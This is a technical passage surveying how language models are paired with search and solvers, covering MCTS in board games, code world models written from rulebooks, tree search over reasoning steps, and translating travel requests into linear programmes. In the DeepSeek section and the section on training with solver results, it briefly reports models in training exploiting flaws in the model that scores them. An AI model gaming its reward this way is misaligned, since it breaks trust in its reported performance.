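In Connect Four, MAV without search was only slightly better than the basic program, and 100 simulations added 244 points. In Hex, where each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, the model alone was already far ahead, and 100 simulations added 171. Schultz and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the complexity of the games but leave the question open. The gains in both games may be slightly overstated, because the versions without search used the most probable band instead of the average. In chess, that choice alone made MAV 48 points weaker. The Hex results also relied on a real rules engine, because MAV had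 not learned to track Hex positions well enough.

How much search helps depends on how much the network has already learned. MAV was trained on values from Stockfish, which had searched each position for at least one second, so even the version without search benefits from earlier searching. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that learned by playing against itself. Its network alone rated 1,658, and 100,000 searches per move raised that to 3,251, though the last tenfold increase in searching added just 137 points. A large language model gives better estimates but produces them much more slowly. MAV needed 40 seconds for 100 simulations, whereas the self-play program needed less than five seconds for 100,000 searches on a consumer graphics card, by its developer's estimate.

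A better network can also replace search. In tests reported in *CHSM8* (2026), a chess model called ChessLFM gained about 310 points from its own search but took 30 times as long per move. Two of the three CHSM8 models still finished slightly ahead of ChessLFM with search, without searching themselves.

### Search written out by the model itself

In all the methods described so far, a separate program stores the search tree and calls the model to fill it in. Schultz and colleagues call this *external* search. They also tried *internal* search, in which the model writes the whole tree as text in a single response.

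To train MAV to write out a search itself, the researchers built search trees from Stockfish's evaluations and turned them into text. They then trained MAV further on a mix of 40% search trees and 60% data of the kind it was originally trained on. The prompt states how many moves to consider and how far to look ahead. The model writes its first estimates, follows the few highest-rated moves, writes out the resulting positions and values, and works back to the current position by *minimax*, a rule that assumes each player will choose their own best move. In one example, MAV first gave the highest value to a move to the square d6. After searching one step further along its three highest-rated lines, it switched to a capture on g6, which was the only winning move.

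Internal search also improved with a larger budget. The model wrote a tree of the requested shape in 99.6% of 5,980 positions. The researchers stopped the internal-search games once either side had a decisive advantage, because the model sometimes moved pieces aimlessly in won positions. The ratings are therefore not directly comparable with those for external search.

An external program counts visits and calculates averages exactly, so the chosen move always follows from the recorded tree. With internal search, the model has to do this itself, and its final move may not agree with the search it has written out.

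That gap appears in models that learned to reason at length without special training on search trees. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row, in which players place pieces anywhere on a four-by-nine board. For the 14 models whose full reasoning was available, they used GPT-5 to convert 9,696 reasoning traces into trees. On average, the models looked at most 1.78 moves ahead, counting each player's move separately. Earlier research estimated that human players look four to six moves ahead.

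Models that considered more first moves won more often. Once the researchers accounted for this, looking further ahead had no measurable effect on winning. They then predicted each model's move from its tree using two methods. One used minimax values from the deepest positions, and the other used only the position right after each candidate move. The one-move method predicted better for every model they compared. On turns where the methods disagreed and one was right, the one-move method was right 1,236 times and minimax 512 times. Chen and colleagues also deleted selected paragraphs of the reasoning in an experiment, and the results were consistent with these findings.

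The models' choices mostly did not reflect the possible futures they wrote out. Reasoning still helped, since GPT-OSS-120B built larger trees and won more games when set to reason for longer. The tree analysis excluded proprietary models such as GPT-5 because they return only summaries of their reasoning, and the strongest current models may behave differently. MAV's internal search did improve with depth and breadth, which suggests that training on complete search trees can teach a model to use them.

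### What an outsider can check

Anyone with a rules engine can check that a move is legal. To guarantee that it plays only legal moves, a program must include a rules engine that removes illegal moves before it chooses one. MAV's own move list is very accurate but does not guarantee legality. For a new game without a rules engine, a language model can try to write one as code, known as a code world model.

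Checking that a move is the best one is much harder. Suppose a move looks excellent against 19 of the opponent's 20 replies but loses to the other one. If the model gives that reply a low prior, the search may stop before examining it and report a winning chance close to 100%. More simulations make this error less likely, but no fixed number rules it out. A high tournament rating doesn't show that a particular move is best either, because it measures average play.

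A complete solution settles the result of a position under perfect play. A position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position the opponent loses, and a loss if every move leads to a position the opponent wins. A solver can apply this rule backwards from finished games. It doesn't have to visit every position, because one reply that refutes a move is enough to discard that move.

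The result can come with a certificate. For a forced checkmate in two moves, the certificate lists White's first move and a mating move for each possible reply. If Black has 20 replies, the list contains 21 White moves, and a rules engine can check them all almost instantly.

Connect Four is small enough to solve exactly, and Schultz and colleagues used an exact solver to produce MAV's training values for it. Chess is far too large to solve, apart from endings with few pieces, so MAV's training values for chess were estimates. Even in Connect Four, the values MAV outputs are a network's approximations of the solver's answers.

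### Searching over reasoning steps

Researchers have applied the same method to mathematics and other reasoning tasks. The position becomes the question plus the reasoning so far, and a move becomes the next reasoning step. The language model proposes several next steps, and the search program chooses which to develop.

In a search over reasoning steps, updating the position is easier than in chess because the program just adds each new step to the text. But there is no complete list of possible next steps, so the search can consider only those the model writes. A line of reasoning also has no ending as clear as checkmate, unless something outside the model can check whether the final answer is right.

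The search depends heavily on its evaluator, which is often a *process reward model*, a second model that scores each step of a solution. If five choices in a row matter and the evaluator scores the right branch highest 80% of the time, a program that always takes the highest-scoring branch stays on the right path in only about a third of cases (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). MCTS can return to a branch it neglected, but it uses the same unreliable scores to decide when to do so.

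*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this research and concludes that search works best when a program can reliably check the final answer, as with numerical answers or software tests. In such areas, studies routinely report gains of 10–40% over taking the model's single most probable answer, but the comparison is weak because search also uses far more computation. On open-ended writing, the gains are usually marginal. With a poor evaluator, more searching can even lower accuracy, because the search gets better at finding answers that the evaluator wrongly scores highly.

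A reliable check changes how the search should back up results through the tree. For code, Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the best result found below each step, since one program that passes the tests is enough. Averaging is safer when scores are noisier. In formal proofs, a proof assistant can check every step exactly, which removes much of this noise.

#### Why DeepSeek dropped it

DeepSeek tried MCTS early in the development of its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), then abandoned the method. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), there were far more possible continuations than in chess. The developers limited how many the program could explore from each point, but this could leave the model stuck on solutions that were better only than similar ones.

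The developers also gave up on process reward models. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step or to judge whether an unfinished argument is correct. They found that a model in training learns to exploit flaws in the model that scores it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, let the model write complete solutions and rewarded it when fixed rules confirmed the final answer. The finished model solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition on its first try, without a search tree. They report that it writes less for easy questions and more for hard ones, and contrast this with Monte Carlo tree search. Their method also depends on a reliable verifier, but only for the final answer.

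#### What later experiments found

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared tree search with best-of-n, a simpler method in which the model writes several complete solutions and the evaluator picks one. They used a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of problems.

| Method | Average accuracy |
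|---|---|
| Best of eight complete solutions | 72.7% |
| Most common answer among eight | 71.4% |
| MCTS | 71.2% |
| Always developing the highest-scoring unfinished solution | 46.0% |
| At least one of eight solutions correct | 79.8% |

The difference between MCTS and best-of-n was not statistically significant, but the tree searches generated considerably more text. The last row shows what a perfect evaluator could have achieved by choosing among the same eight solutions. The model often wrote a correct solution that the evaluator did not pick.

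The evaluator's scores were also less reliable earlier in a solution. Their correlation with correctness was about 0.5 near the end, but only about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This is a bigger problem for tree search than for best-of-n, because many tree searches use scores for unfinished solutions at every branch, while best-of-n doesn't need them. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one pair of models, but they expect similar results wherever an evaluator has the same weaknesses.

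By contrast, *MedCoast* (November 2026) reports that MCTS with a trained step evaluator beat majority voting on two sets of biomedical questions. MCTS kept improving with more computation, while voting soon levelled off. But voting uses no evaluator, so this comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the tree search and how much from the evaluator. A fairer test would compare MCTS with best-of-n using the same evaluator's scores.

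Even when tree search is as accurate as simpler methods, its extra computation is a disadvantage. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) notes that MCTS often generates dozens of times more tokens than simpler methods, because the program writes many passages only to decide which branch to follow. For easy questions, or when evaluation takes most of the available compute, Wei and colleagues suggest generating a few complete answers and ranking them or taking a vote.

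Some researchers have since returned to using MCTS during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) divides solutions into pieces of 256 tokens and allows up to about 64 pieces in a row. Longer pieces produced fewer branches and made the search less likely to find a correct solution. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a collection of research summaries from DAIR.AI, the resulting model averaged 62.95% on six mathematics benchmarks, 1.25 percentage points more than an earlier model of the same size, and took far less computation to train. The program also stored verified solutions and skipped the full search when the same problems came up again.

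## Having the model write a game's rules as code, then searching with them

Monte Carlo tree search needs a rules engine, and a game that someone invented last week has none. A language model can write one, a *code world model*, from the rulebook. (The term has a second meaning. As *Code World Model* (2026) notes, FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, trained a language model to simulate the running of code.)

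The model writes the code once, before play starts. The search then runs without the model, and the code gives the same result for the same move every time. People can also read and correct the code. The quality of play depends on whether the code matches the real game.

### From a rulebook to working code

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, developed the procedure at Google DeepMind. Their program first plays five games with random moves and records every position, the legal moves, what each player could see and the scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives these records with the written rules and writes a set of Python functions that:

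- list the legal moves in a position
- return the position that follows a move, and report whether the game is over
- give the probability of each dice roll or card deal
- show what each player can see
- calculate the scores

The program then turns the recorded games into unit tests, which compare the code's output with a known result. For example, if a disc dropped into column 3 landed on the bottom row in a recorded game of Connect Four, one test makes the same move and checks that the resulting board matches the recorded one. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and rewrites the code. The program keeps several versions and usually repairs one that passes many tests or has had few repairs, so a bad rewrite does not end the attempt. The program stops when a version passes every test, or after 500 calls to Gemini. Connect Four took two calls on average, a newly invented chess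 variant about five, and backgammon about 17.

Monte Carlo tree search then uses this code as it would a hand-written rules engine, running 1,000 simulations per move. It usually evaluates a new position by playing ten random games from it. Gemini can also write a function that estimates who is winning, but the records contain no correct values to test it against, so the researchers had several versions compete inside the generated code and kept the best. Using this function improved play in only two of the ten games.

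### Games with hidden information

A poker player cannot see the opponent's cards, so the program cannot search from the real position. Instead, it guesses a complete position, searches from there, and repeats this with other guesses. It pools the results from positions that the player cannot tell apart.

Gemini writes an extra function to make these guesses. Suppose a deck has only a jack, a queen and a king, and the player holds the king. The function must return a history of the game, including the deal, in which the opponent holds the jack or the queen. To test it, the program replays that history in the generated code and checks that the player would have seen exactly what they saw. A guess that passes is possible, but the test doesn't check whether the function makes each guess in the right proportion. A function that always gave the opponent the jack could pass every test as long as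 that card stayed hidden.

In the main experiments, the sample games revealed the hidden cards afterwards, so the tests could check every position. Lehrach and colleagues also tried a harder version, with records of only what one player saw and did. The tests could then check only that the guessed histories reproduced those observations and that the code ran without crashing. The code was less accurate, but its results against Gemini mostly held up.

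### How well the code-based player did

The researchers used ten games, half of them with hidden information. They invented four of the games, so Gemini could not have seen those in training. The code-based player's main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly and had the same rulebook and sample games. The code-based player went first in 100 matches against Gemini and second in another 100. The researchers reported that it equalled or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games.

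| Game | Result for the code-based player | Matches Gemini forfeited, of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | 200 wins | 200 |
| Generalised noughts and crosses (new) | 182 wins, 17 losses, 1 draw | 0 |
| Generalised chess (new) | 200 wins | 189 |
| Bargaining | 8.9 points a match, against 4.0 | 1 |
| Leduc poker | Ahead by 0.8 a match, with high variance | 0 |
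| Gin rummy | Ahead by 122 points a match | 199 |
| Quadranto (new) | 166 wins, 26 losses, 8 draws | 16 |
| Hand of War (new) | 68 wins, 118 losses, 14 draws | 16 |

A player forfeited by attempting an illegal move, crashing or running out of time, and the arena did not show players which moves were legal. In backgammon, generalised chess and gin rummy, forfeits account for nearly all of Gemini's losses, so these games are weak evidence that search chose better moves. Connect Four and generalised noughts and crosses are stronger evidence, because Gemini lost 382 of those 400 matches and forfeited only three.

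If illegal moves are the main problem, a much smaller program may be enough. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write only a legality check, then used it to reject the same model's illegal moves. Test play on 145 text games recorded no illegal moves. With this check, Gemini 2.5 Flash won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games and lost 38.2%. This approach still relies on the model for strategy, whereas a full code world model lets the program look ahead.

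Gin rummy was the clearest failure. After 500 calls, the code passed only 78% of its own tests and 75% of tests from fresh games. These figures come from the detailed results in Lehrach and colleagues' paper, while the main text gives 84% and 79%. The researchers blame the game's scoring, which has several stages and special cases. The code-based player beat Gemini by a large margin because Gemini forfeited matches. Against an opponent that searched with the true rules, the code-based player forfeited 94% of its matches.

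Highly accurate code did not guarantee good play either. In backgammon, the code was right on 99.93% of 10,000 moves from new games, but the player using it lost about 92% of its matches against a player running the same search on the true rules. However, according to the paper's main text, neither player clearly won any of the games without hidden information, which include backgammon. The results do not show whether rare errors in the code caused the losses.

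In Hand of War, the code passed all its tests and was right on 98% of new moves. The player using it still forfeited 50 of the 200 matches against Gemini and lost more often than it won against an opponent that moved at random. The function that guesses histories probably caused these failures. With a simpler function that guessed only the current position, the player forfeited none of its matches against Gemini.

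### A rule that the sample games miss

Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied how code can pass every test and still play badly. He used Lehrach and colleagues' chess variant, which is played on a five-by-five board and won by capturing the enemy general. He added a tiebreak that gives the win to the player with more pieces if both generals survive for 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately.

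Random players usually lose a general long before the limit, and the tiebreak decided only 2.5% of their games. It decides about half of the games between competent players, here meaning those that use Monte Carlo tree search. Code without the tiebreak treats those endings as draws, so a player using it doesn't count being a piece down at the limit as a disadvantage.

To measure how much the omission weakened play, Aguilar Martín had two copies of the same search program play each other, one with the true rules and the other with code that lacked the tiebreak. Over 2,400 games, the copy without the tiebreak scored 40.4%, counting a draw as half a win. When both copies had the true rules, the score was 49.5%. The difference of 9.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 6.5 to 11.7.

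This problem barely shows in an overall accuracy figure. Code without the tiebreak is right on at least 98% of the positions its search visits, because the rule matters in less than 1% of them, but those few positions decide many of the games.

Aguilar Martín wrote the losing code by hand so that the missing rule would be the only difference. He then repeated the experiment with code from GPT-5.4 mini, giving it a rulebook without the tiebreak and running the whole procedure 20 times. The code passed every test in nine runs, and in those runs the tiebreak had not decided any of the sample games. Players using this code scored 34.5%. They may have lost by more than players using the handwritten code because the generated code had other mistakes. When the rulebook included the tiebreak, the code passed in all 20 runs and players using it scored 47.1%.

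### How many sample games are enough

Let r be the rule's *rarity*, the chance that it shows up in one random game. One game misses it with probability 1 − r, so N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. Multiplying this by the *play cost*, the drop in score when the rule is missing, gives the expected harm:

harm = play cost × (1 − rarity)ᴺ

The table applies this to the tiebreak, with a rarity of 2.5% and a play cost of 9.1 points:

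| Sample games | Chance that all of them miss the rule | Expected harm, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 88% | 8.0 |
| 20 | 60% | 5.5 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.7 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.06 |

Lehrach and colleagues used five sample games and also gave the model the written rules, so it did not have to learn each rule from the samples. But five games would rarely expose a mistake in how the model had coded a rule like this tiebreak. A 95% chance of seeing a rule at least once requires roughly 3 / r random games, where r is the fraction of games in which the rule appears. That is about 120 games for this tiebreak and 3,000 for a rule that appears in one game in a thousand.

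The chance of missing the rule is derived mathematically and is exact for independent random games. The loss in play is a measurement from one game and one search program, and the 9.1 points come from the hand-written code. Aguilar Martín also proved that this loss cannot exceed the chance that the search ever uses the code where it is wrong. He assumes, but has not proved, that the loss stays about the same as a rule becomes rarer. His measurements roughly matched this assumption.

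The formula also assumes that the model will code any rule that appears in the samples, but the model often failed to do so.

Games may have few rules that seldom come up but strongly affect play. When Aguilar Martín tried six other rules in Connect Four and the chess variant, every rule that strongly affected play came up in at least 12% of random games. The chance that such a rule never comes up in 40 sample games is less than 1%. For noughts and crosses, he checked one generated program on all 5,478 reachable positions and found no error that could affect play.

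The same weakness can affect the function that guesses hidden information. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with Beacon, a game he designed for the purpose. Each player has a secret type and must make eight correct moves to survive. Those moves reveal the player's type, which the other player must then guess. Two players moving at random both survive about once in 65,000 games. He altered a correct guessing function by hand to give the wrong type only in the final round. It passed all 8,156 checks drawn from 2,000 random games, but lost all 1,200 games against a player with the correct function.

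### Testing where the search goes, and completing the rulebook

One remedy is to test the code on positions that the search program reaches. In Beacon, replacing one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players exposed the error. The players need a trusted copy of the game, because a program searching with faulty code might avoid the positions that reveal its faults.

The tests must also cover each function separately. Aguilar Martín asked for a version of noughts and crosses in which neither player can see the centre square, but left that rule out of the rulebook. The generated code passed every test of moves and results but showed players the correct view in only 2% of cases.

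Better tests reveal a missing rule but may not lead the model to add it. When Aguilar Martín supplied 54 real examples of the tiebreak and allowed 12 rounds of repairs, neither of the two GPT-5.4 models he tried coded the rule. In another experiment, the error messages showed that the code had recorded a draw where the true result was a win, but all 12 resulting programs still lacked the tiebreak. When the rulebook included the tiebreak, the model coded it correctly on the first attempt.

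He concludes that these models translate written rules without inferring missing ones, so the best remedy is to complete the rulebook before the model writes code. A few runs with Qwen3-Coder and Claude Sonnet gave the same result, but he leaves open whether stronger models could infer the missing rule.

Some agents have to infer a game's rules because nobody has written them down. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) points out that many programs may fit a small number of observed moves. Its agent revises its code as it sees more of the game, replacing special cases with simpler rules. *Tycho* (2026) describes another agent for these games, which checks its code by replaying its recent attempts. It checks outcomes separately from movement, since code can predict every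 movement correctly and still be wrong about the goal or a hazard.

A new game may also have no trusted implementation to test against. Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, had a strong language model read the rules and write roughly five short playthroughs per game, which served as tests. They also checked general properties, such as whether an unfinished game always has a legal move. Code from GPT-4o, an older model, scored 85% on these general checks but only 34% on the playthroughs, and 0% on those for gin rummy. Code can therefore score well on general checks and still get the game's rules wrong. The playthroughs may contain mistakes too, because a model wrote them.

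### Simulators for work outside games

Few activities outside games have a complete rulebook. *Specification-Driven Generation and Evaluation of Discrete-Event World Models via the DEVS Formalism* (2026), which has a model write simulators of step-by-step processes, notes that descriptions in ordinary language always leave some details unspecified. Developers often test whether such a simulator reproduces past records, but users mostly want to know what would happen if something changed.

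Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, give an example from loan applications. Every applicant in the records took exactly one day to complete a form. A model-written simulator always used one day instead of the recorded times, so it reproduced the records perfectly. When one applicant's time was changed to one second, the simulator's prediction was a full day late.

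The researchers tested 62 simulators written by two Claude models for loans, pharmacies, factories and computer operations. The simulators gave 277 wrong answers to what-if questions, about 4.4% of all their answers. When each simulator was required to reproduce the relevant records, 207 wrong answers remained. Most of the 277 were answers to questions that changed how often cases took each route through the process, and those frequencies had never varied in the records.

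Tests aimed at the requested change worked much better. For example, if a question changes how long one task takes, the test changes that time for another case and checks that the results for that case change while everything that happened earlier stays the same. With these tests, only 5 wrong answers remained, and users still got an answer to 80.1% of the questions. The tests also rejected 7.1% of the correct answers.

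The simulators did not adapt when the rules changed. After the researchers added one worker to a team, 47% of the answers were wrong. Every simulator failed to reproduce the new records, so the checks rejected all the answers, including the correct ones.

Code has a clear advantage when its rules are right, because errors do not build up from step to step. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) compared generated code with a language model that predicted each step directly, using three small simulations, including a software team's backlog and a medical triage queue. The code matched the true result at every step in all 24 runs of 20 steps, while the language model made at least one error in every run. But when a weak model wrote the code, the checks accepted every program, although none handled all the rules correctly. The checks tested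 only whether the code ran and respected certain stated limits.

In physical tasks, testing plans in the real system before acting can correct for mistakes in the generated code. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) used generated code to plan simulated movements and reached the goal in 69.0% of cases, 23.5 percentage points more than the best earlier method of this kind. Planning with the code worked nearly as well as planning with the true physics engine for navigation and grasping, but worse for pushing objects. Running a short list of promising plans through the true engine closed most of that gap.

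## Turning a travel request into a linear programme

A traveller wants the best combination of flights, hotels and sights within limits on time and money. Planning the trip doesn't require a game tree because there is no opponent. A language model can translate the traveller's request into a few lines of algebra called a linear programme. A solver then finds the best combination and can prove that no other is better.

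### From a request to algebra

Suppose a traveller has 7 hours and €60 for a day in a city and is choosing among four activities. The points show how much the traveller wants each one.

| Activity | Hours | Cost | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Museum | 4 | €20 | 6 |
| Boat trip | 3 | €40 | 5 |
| Park | 2 | free | 2 |
| Gallery | 5 | €30 | 5 |

The *variables* represent the decisions. Here they are m, b, p and g, one for each activity, and each is 1 if the traveller does the activity and 0 if not. The *objective* is the total to maximise or minimise, and the *constraints* are the limits:

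maximise 6m + 5b + 2p + 5g

with 4m + 3b + 2p + 5g ≤ 7 (hours)

and 20m + 40b + 30g ≤ 60 (euros)

The problem is *linear* because each formula only multiplies variables by fixed numbers and adds the results. If the variables could take any value between 0 and 1, the problem would be a linear programme. Because a traveller can't take half a boat trip, the variables must be whole numbers, which makes it a mixed-integer programme.

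Variables that are either 0 or 1 can also express simple logic. The constraint m + g ≤ 1 rules out visiting both the museum and the gallery, and b ≤ p allows the boat trip only if the traveller also goes to the park.

### Proving that a plan is the best

The museum and the boat trip together take exactly 7 hours, cost exactly €60 and score 11 points. To show that no plan scores more, we can value each hour at 1 point. The museum scores 6 points and takes 4 hours, so it has a surplus of 2 points. The boat trip also has a surplus of 2, while the park and the gallery have none.

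Any plan's score is the price of its hours plus the surpluses of its activities. A plan can use at most 7 hours, at a price of 1 each, and the surpluses add at most 2 + 2, so no plan can score more than 11. This argument is a certificate that anyone can check by hand.

The same method works with a price on each limited resource. As long as no price is negative, every plan's score is at most:

7 × hour price + 60 × euro price + the sum of all positive surpluses

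A surplus is now an activity's points minus the price of the hours and euros it uses. The proof above set the euro price at zero. Badly chosen prices still give a true limit, but a less useful one. At 2 points an hour, for example, the formula shows that no plan exceeds 14. If a linear programme has a best answer, some set of prices gives a limit equal to that answer's points total, and the solver can return those prices with the answer. If the variables must be whole numbers, such prices may not exist.

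### When activities can't be divided

If the budget falls to €50, the traveller can no longer afford both the museum and the boat trip. The best plan is then the museum and the park, which scores 8 points, but no single set of prices can prove that this plan is the best.

A solver can prove it with *branch and bound*. It first solves the *relaxed problem*, which has the same constraints but allows fractions. The best answer to this problem is the whole museum, three-quarters of the boat trip and three-eighths of the park, for 10.5 points. The relaxed problem also allows every real plan, so no real plan can score more than 10.5.

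The solver then picks a fractional variable, here the boat trip, and considers separately the plans with it and the plans without it. It solves the relaxed problem for each case and splits again where necessary:

| Case | Best relaxed score | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| No boat | 9 | Split on the gallery |
| No boat, no gallery | 8 | Museum and park: a real plan |
| No boat, gallery | 8 | Cannot beat 8, so discard |
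| Boat | 10 | Split on the museum |
| Boat and museum | none | Costs €60, so discard |
| Boat, no museum | 8.67 | Scores are whole numbers, so at most 8: discard |

The four cases that need no further splitting cover every possible plan, and none allows more than 8 points. The certificate is now the list of cases, with a set of prices for each except the one that breaks the budget. For a large problem, this list can be too long to check by hand.

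A solver that runs out of time can still report the best plan it has found and a limit on how much better any other plan could be. If it stopped after the first split here, it would have shown that no plan scores more than 10.

### When the model leaves out the budget

Suppose the budget is €50 but the language model leaves out the budget constraint. The solver returns the museum and the boat trip, with a proof that 11 points is the best possible score. That plan costs €60, and the best plan within the budget scores only 8.

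The limit of 11 points also holds for the real problem, because adding a budget cannot raise the best score. But the proof leaves out the budget, so checking it does not show that the plan is over budget.

### Travel systems built on optimisers and planners

*To the Globe (TTG)* (Ju, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system from Meta that plans flights and hotels for trips of several days. A language model trained for the task converts each request into a form with fixed fields, such as total budget, cabin class and hotel rating. The mixed-integer solver SCIP then finds the cheapest trip that meets the requirements in the form.

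The program divides the trip into time slots. For each place and slot, a variable is 1 if the traveller is there and 0 if not. In every slot these variables must add up to 1, since nobody can be in two places at once. Other constraints make bookings match the traveller's location. If f is 1 when the traveller books a flight, and u is 1 when they are in the departure city at take-off, then f ≤ u rules out flights from cities they aren't in.

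The developers wrote these rules, so the language model can't leave any out or add new ones. For example, the form has fields for a hotel's price, rating and brand, but none for a swimming pool.

To test the translation, the researchers generated forms at random, had Llama 3 turn each one into an ordinary request, and checked whether the trained model could recover the form. It got every field right for 92.0% of about 21,800 requests. Accuracy fell from 95.9% with four airline constraints to below 80% with seven or eight. Some of these errors came from Llama, which had left a constraint, such as a ban on overnight flights, out of the request.

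Ju and colleagues also measured how much the errors mattered. They divided the cost of the best trip by the cost of the trip returned, and gave a score of 0 if the trip broke a constraint. The average score was 0.979 for all requests, but 0.726 for requests where the form contained a mistake.

The system replied in about 5 seconds, of which the solver took about 0.6. In a survey of 1,385 frequent travellers, 53.3% of ratings for how well the trip satisfied the request were top marks, and 13.3% were among the three lowest marks. Respondents did not rate whether the trips were optimal, because judging that would take a traveller hours of research.

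The number of constraints grows quickly when a trip also includes sights and restaurants. *ChinaTravel* (2024) tried To the Globe's method on its own larger benchmark, where the full data would have produced more than 10 billion constraints. Even after a language model narrowed the choice to 22 places, the solver found a plan within 15 minutes for only 23% of two-day trips and 6% of three-day trips.

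*TRIP-PAL*, from J.P. Morgan (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024), uses an automated planner instead of a mixed-integer solver. A language model collects information about the city and the traveller and converts it into data for the planner, which then finds the valid plan with the highest total value to the traveller. In tests on various kinds of trip, this combination produced better plans than a language model alone.

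The planner works only with the data it receives, so a plan can be optimal by those figures and still fail in practice. If the language model allows one hour for a museum that takes three, the planner will fill the other two hours with something else.

Google's system relies on the language model for taste and on an optimiser for logistics. Zhai and Awasthi (2025), in *Optimizing LLM-based trip planning*, describe how it produces itineraries for Google Search:

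1. A Gemini model drafts a trip, with a suggested duration and level of importance for each activity.
2. The program adds current opening hours and travel times, and searches for substitute activities.
3. For each small set of activities, it finds the best schedule for a single day. It scores the schedule mainly on whether it is feasible and how closely it follows the draft.
4. Starting from the draft, it swaps activities between days as long as a swap raises the total score.

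The last step is a *local search*. It can stop at a trip that no single swap would improve but a larger rearrangement would, so it doesn't prove that the trip is the best one. Zhai and Awasthi give examples but no accuracy figures. When a user asked for lesser-known museums in New York, the system suggested only lesser-known ones with Gemini's draft, but included the Metropolitan Museum and the Guggenheim without it. For San Francisco, the optimiser regrouped a day that would have sent the user across the city.

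### How accurately models write optimisation problems

The developers of these travel systems fixed most of the structure in advance. A harder task is to write the whole optimisation problem from a text about, say, factory schedules or delivery routes. Researchers usually run the generated code and count it as correct if its best value matches a reference answer. The table gives the best results listed in the survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), alongside the share of faulty problems that Xiao, Xie and colleagues found in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs* (2025).

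| Benchmark | Problems | Best reported accuracy | Faulty problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt (simple word problems) | 289 | 97.3% | at least 26.4% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 652 | 96% | at least 8.1% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 211 | 85.8% | at least 23.7% |
| IndustryOR (industrial cases) | 100 | 57% | at least 54.0% |
| RetailOpt-190 (many interacting constraints) | 190 | 31.1% | not examined; solutions checked by hand |

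The survey dates from June 2026, so the strongest models of late 2026 probably score higher.

Xiao and colleagues had 11 experts look for errors, with at least three confirming each one. Some descriptions were illogical or lacked information needed to solve the problem, and some reference answers were wrong. A score of 97.3% on a test with so many faults is hard to interpret, because the system may have been tested on a corrected version, the faults may not have affected the answers, or the system may have matched some wrong reference answers.

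Scores for the same system also vary. The 57% on IndustryOR is for a system called LLMOPT, but *Solver-Informed RL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) lists a version of LLMOPT at 29%. Many researchers now use cleaned subsets. *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), for example, keeps only 42 of IndustryOR's 100 problems. Small differences between published scores therefore mean little unless the researchers used the same version of the benchmark.

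A broader test from October 2026 combined 3,034 problems from 12 benchmarks. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OptiMind, a system built on a small model trained with expert guidance, answered 62.1% of them correctly. The software around the model also matters. *ORPilot* (2026) reports that its own pipeline scored 46% on IndustryOR and an earlier one, OptiMUS-0.3, scored 37%, both using the older model GPT-4o.

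Models often choose the right kind of formula but put the wrong numbers in it. For the day trip, a model might structure the budget constraint correctly but use the boat's price for the gallery. Gao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Models Can Model, But Can't Bind*, tested more than ten models and found that accuracy fell sharply as the amount of data grew, even for simple formulas. Putting the numbers in a structured file that the generated code could read directly recovered 12 to 27 percentage points of accuracy, but the researchers prepared those files with help that a real user would not have. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that they trained only to connect data to formulas matched a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the whole task.

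### Training on solver results

A solver can also help train the language model. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B write an analysis, a mathematical formulation and code for each training problem. The model earned rewards for following the format, producing code that ran, and reaching the reference value. In a second stage, correct answers earned a bonus if they used advanced modelling techniques.

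| Benchmark | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NL4Opt | 65.7% | 96.3% |
| MAMO EasyLP | 81.9% | 90.0% |
| MAMO ComplexLP | 17.1% | 62.1% |
| IndustryOR | 19.0% | 33.0% |
| OptMATH | 4.1% | 29.0% |

The average after training, 62.1%, was slightly above the 61.0% for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters.

Chen and colleagues penalised the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour in the formulation and the code, but not in the analysis that came before them. With this penalty, 88.1% of the programs for OptMATH ran and returned a result, compared with 72.5% without any penalty.

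The reference values came from language models too. For each training problem, a model made ten attempts in different roles, and a vote chose the answer. The choice also depended on whether the attempts agreed on maximising or minimising and on the number of whole-number variables. Voting makes a mistake in a single attempt less likely to become the reference answer, but one shared by most attempts still can.

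Another weakness of rewarding the final value is that a program can get it right with a constraint missing. In *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes* (2026), a response earns the main reward only when its complete program gives the right result. With the original budget of €60, the day trip scores 11 with or without the budget constraint, so training would reward both versions equally.

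### Catching a missing or reversed constraint

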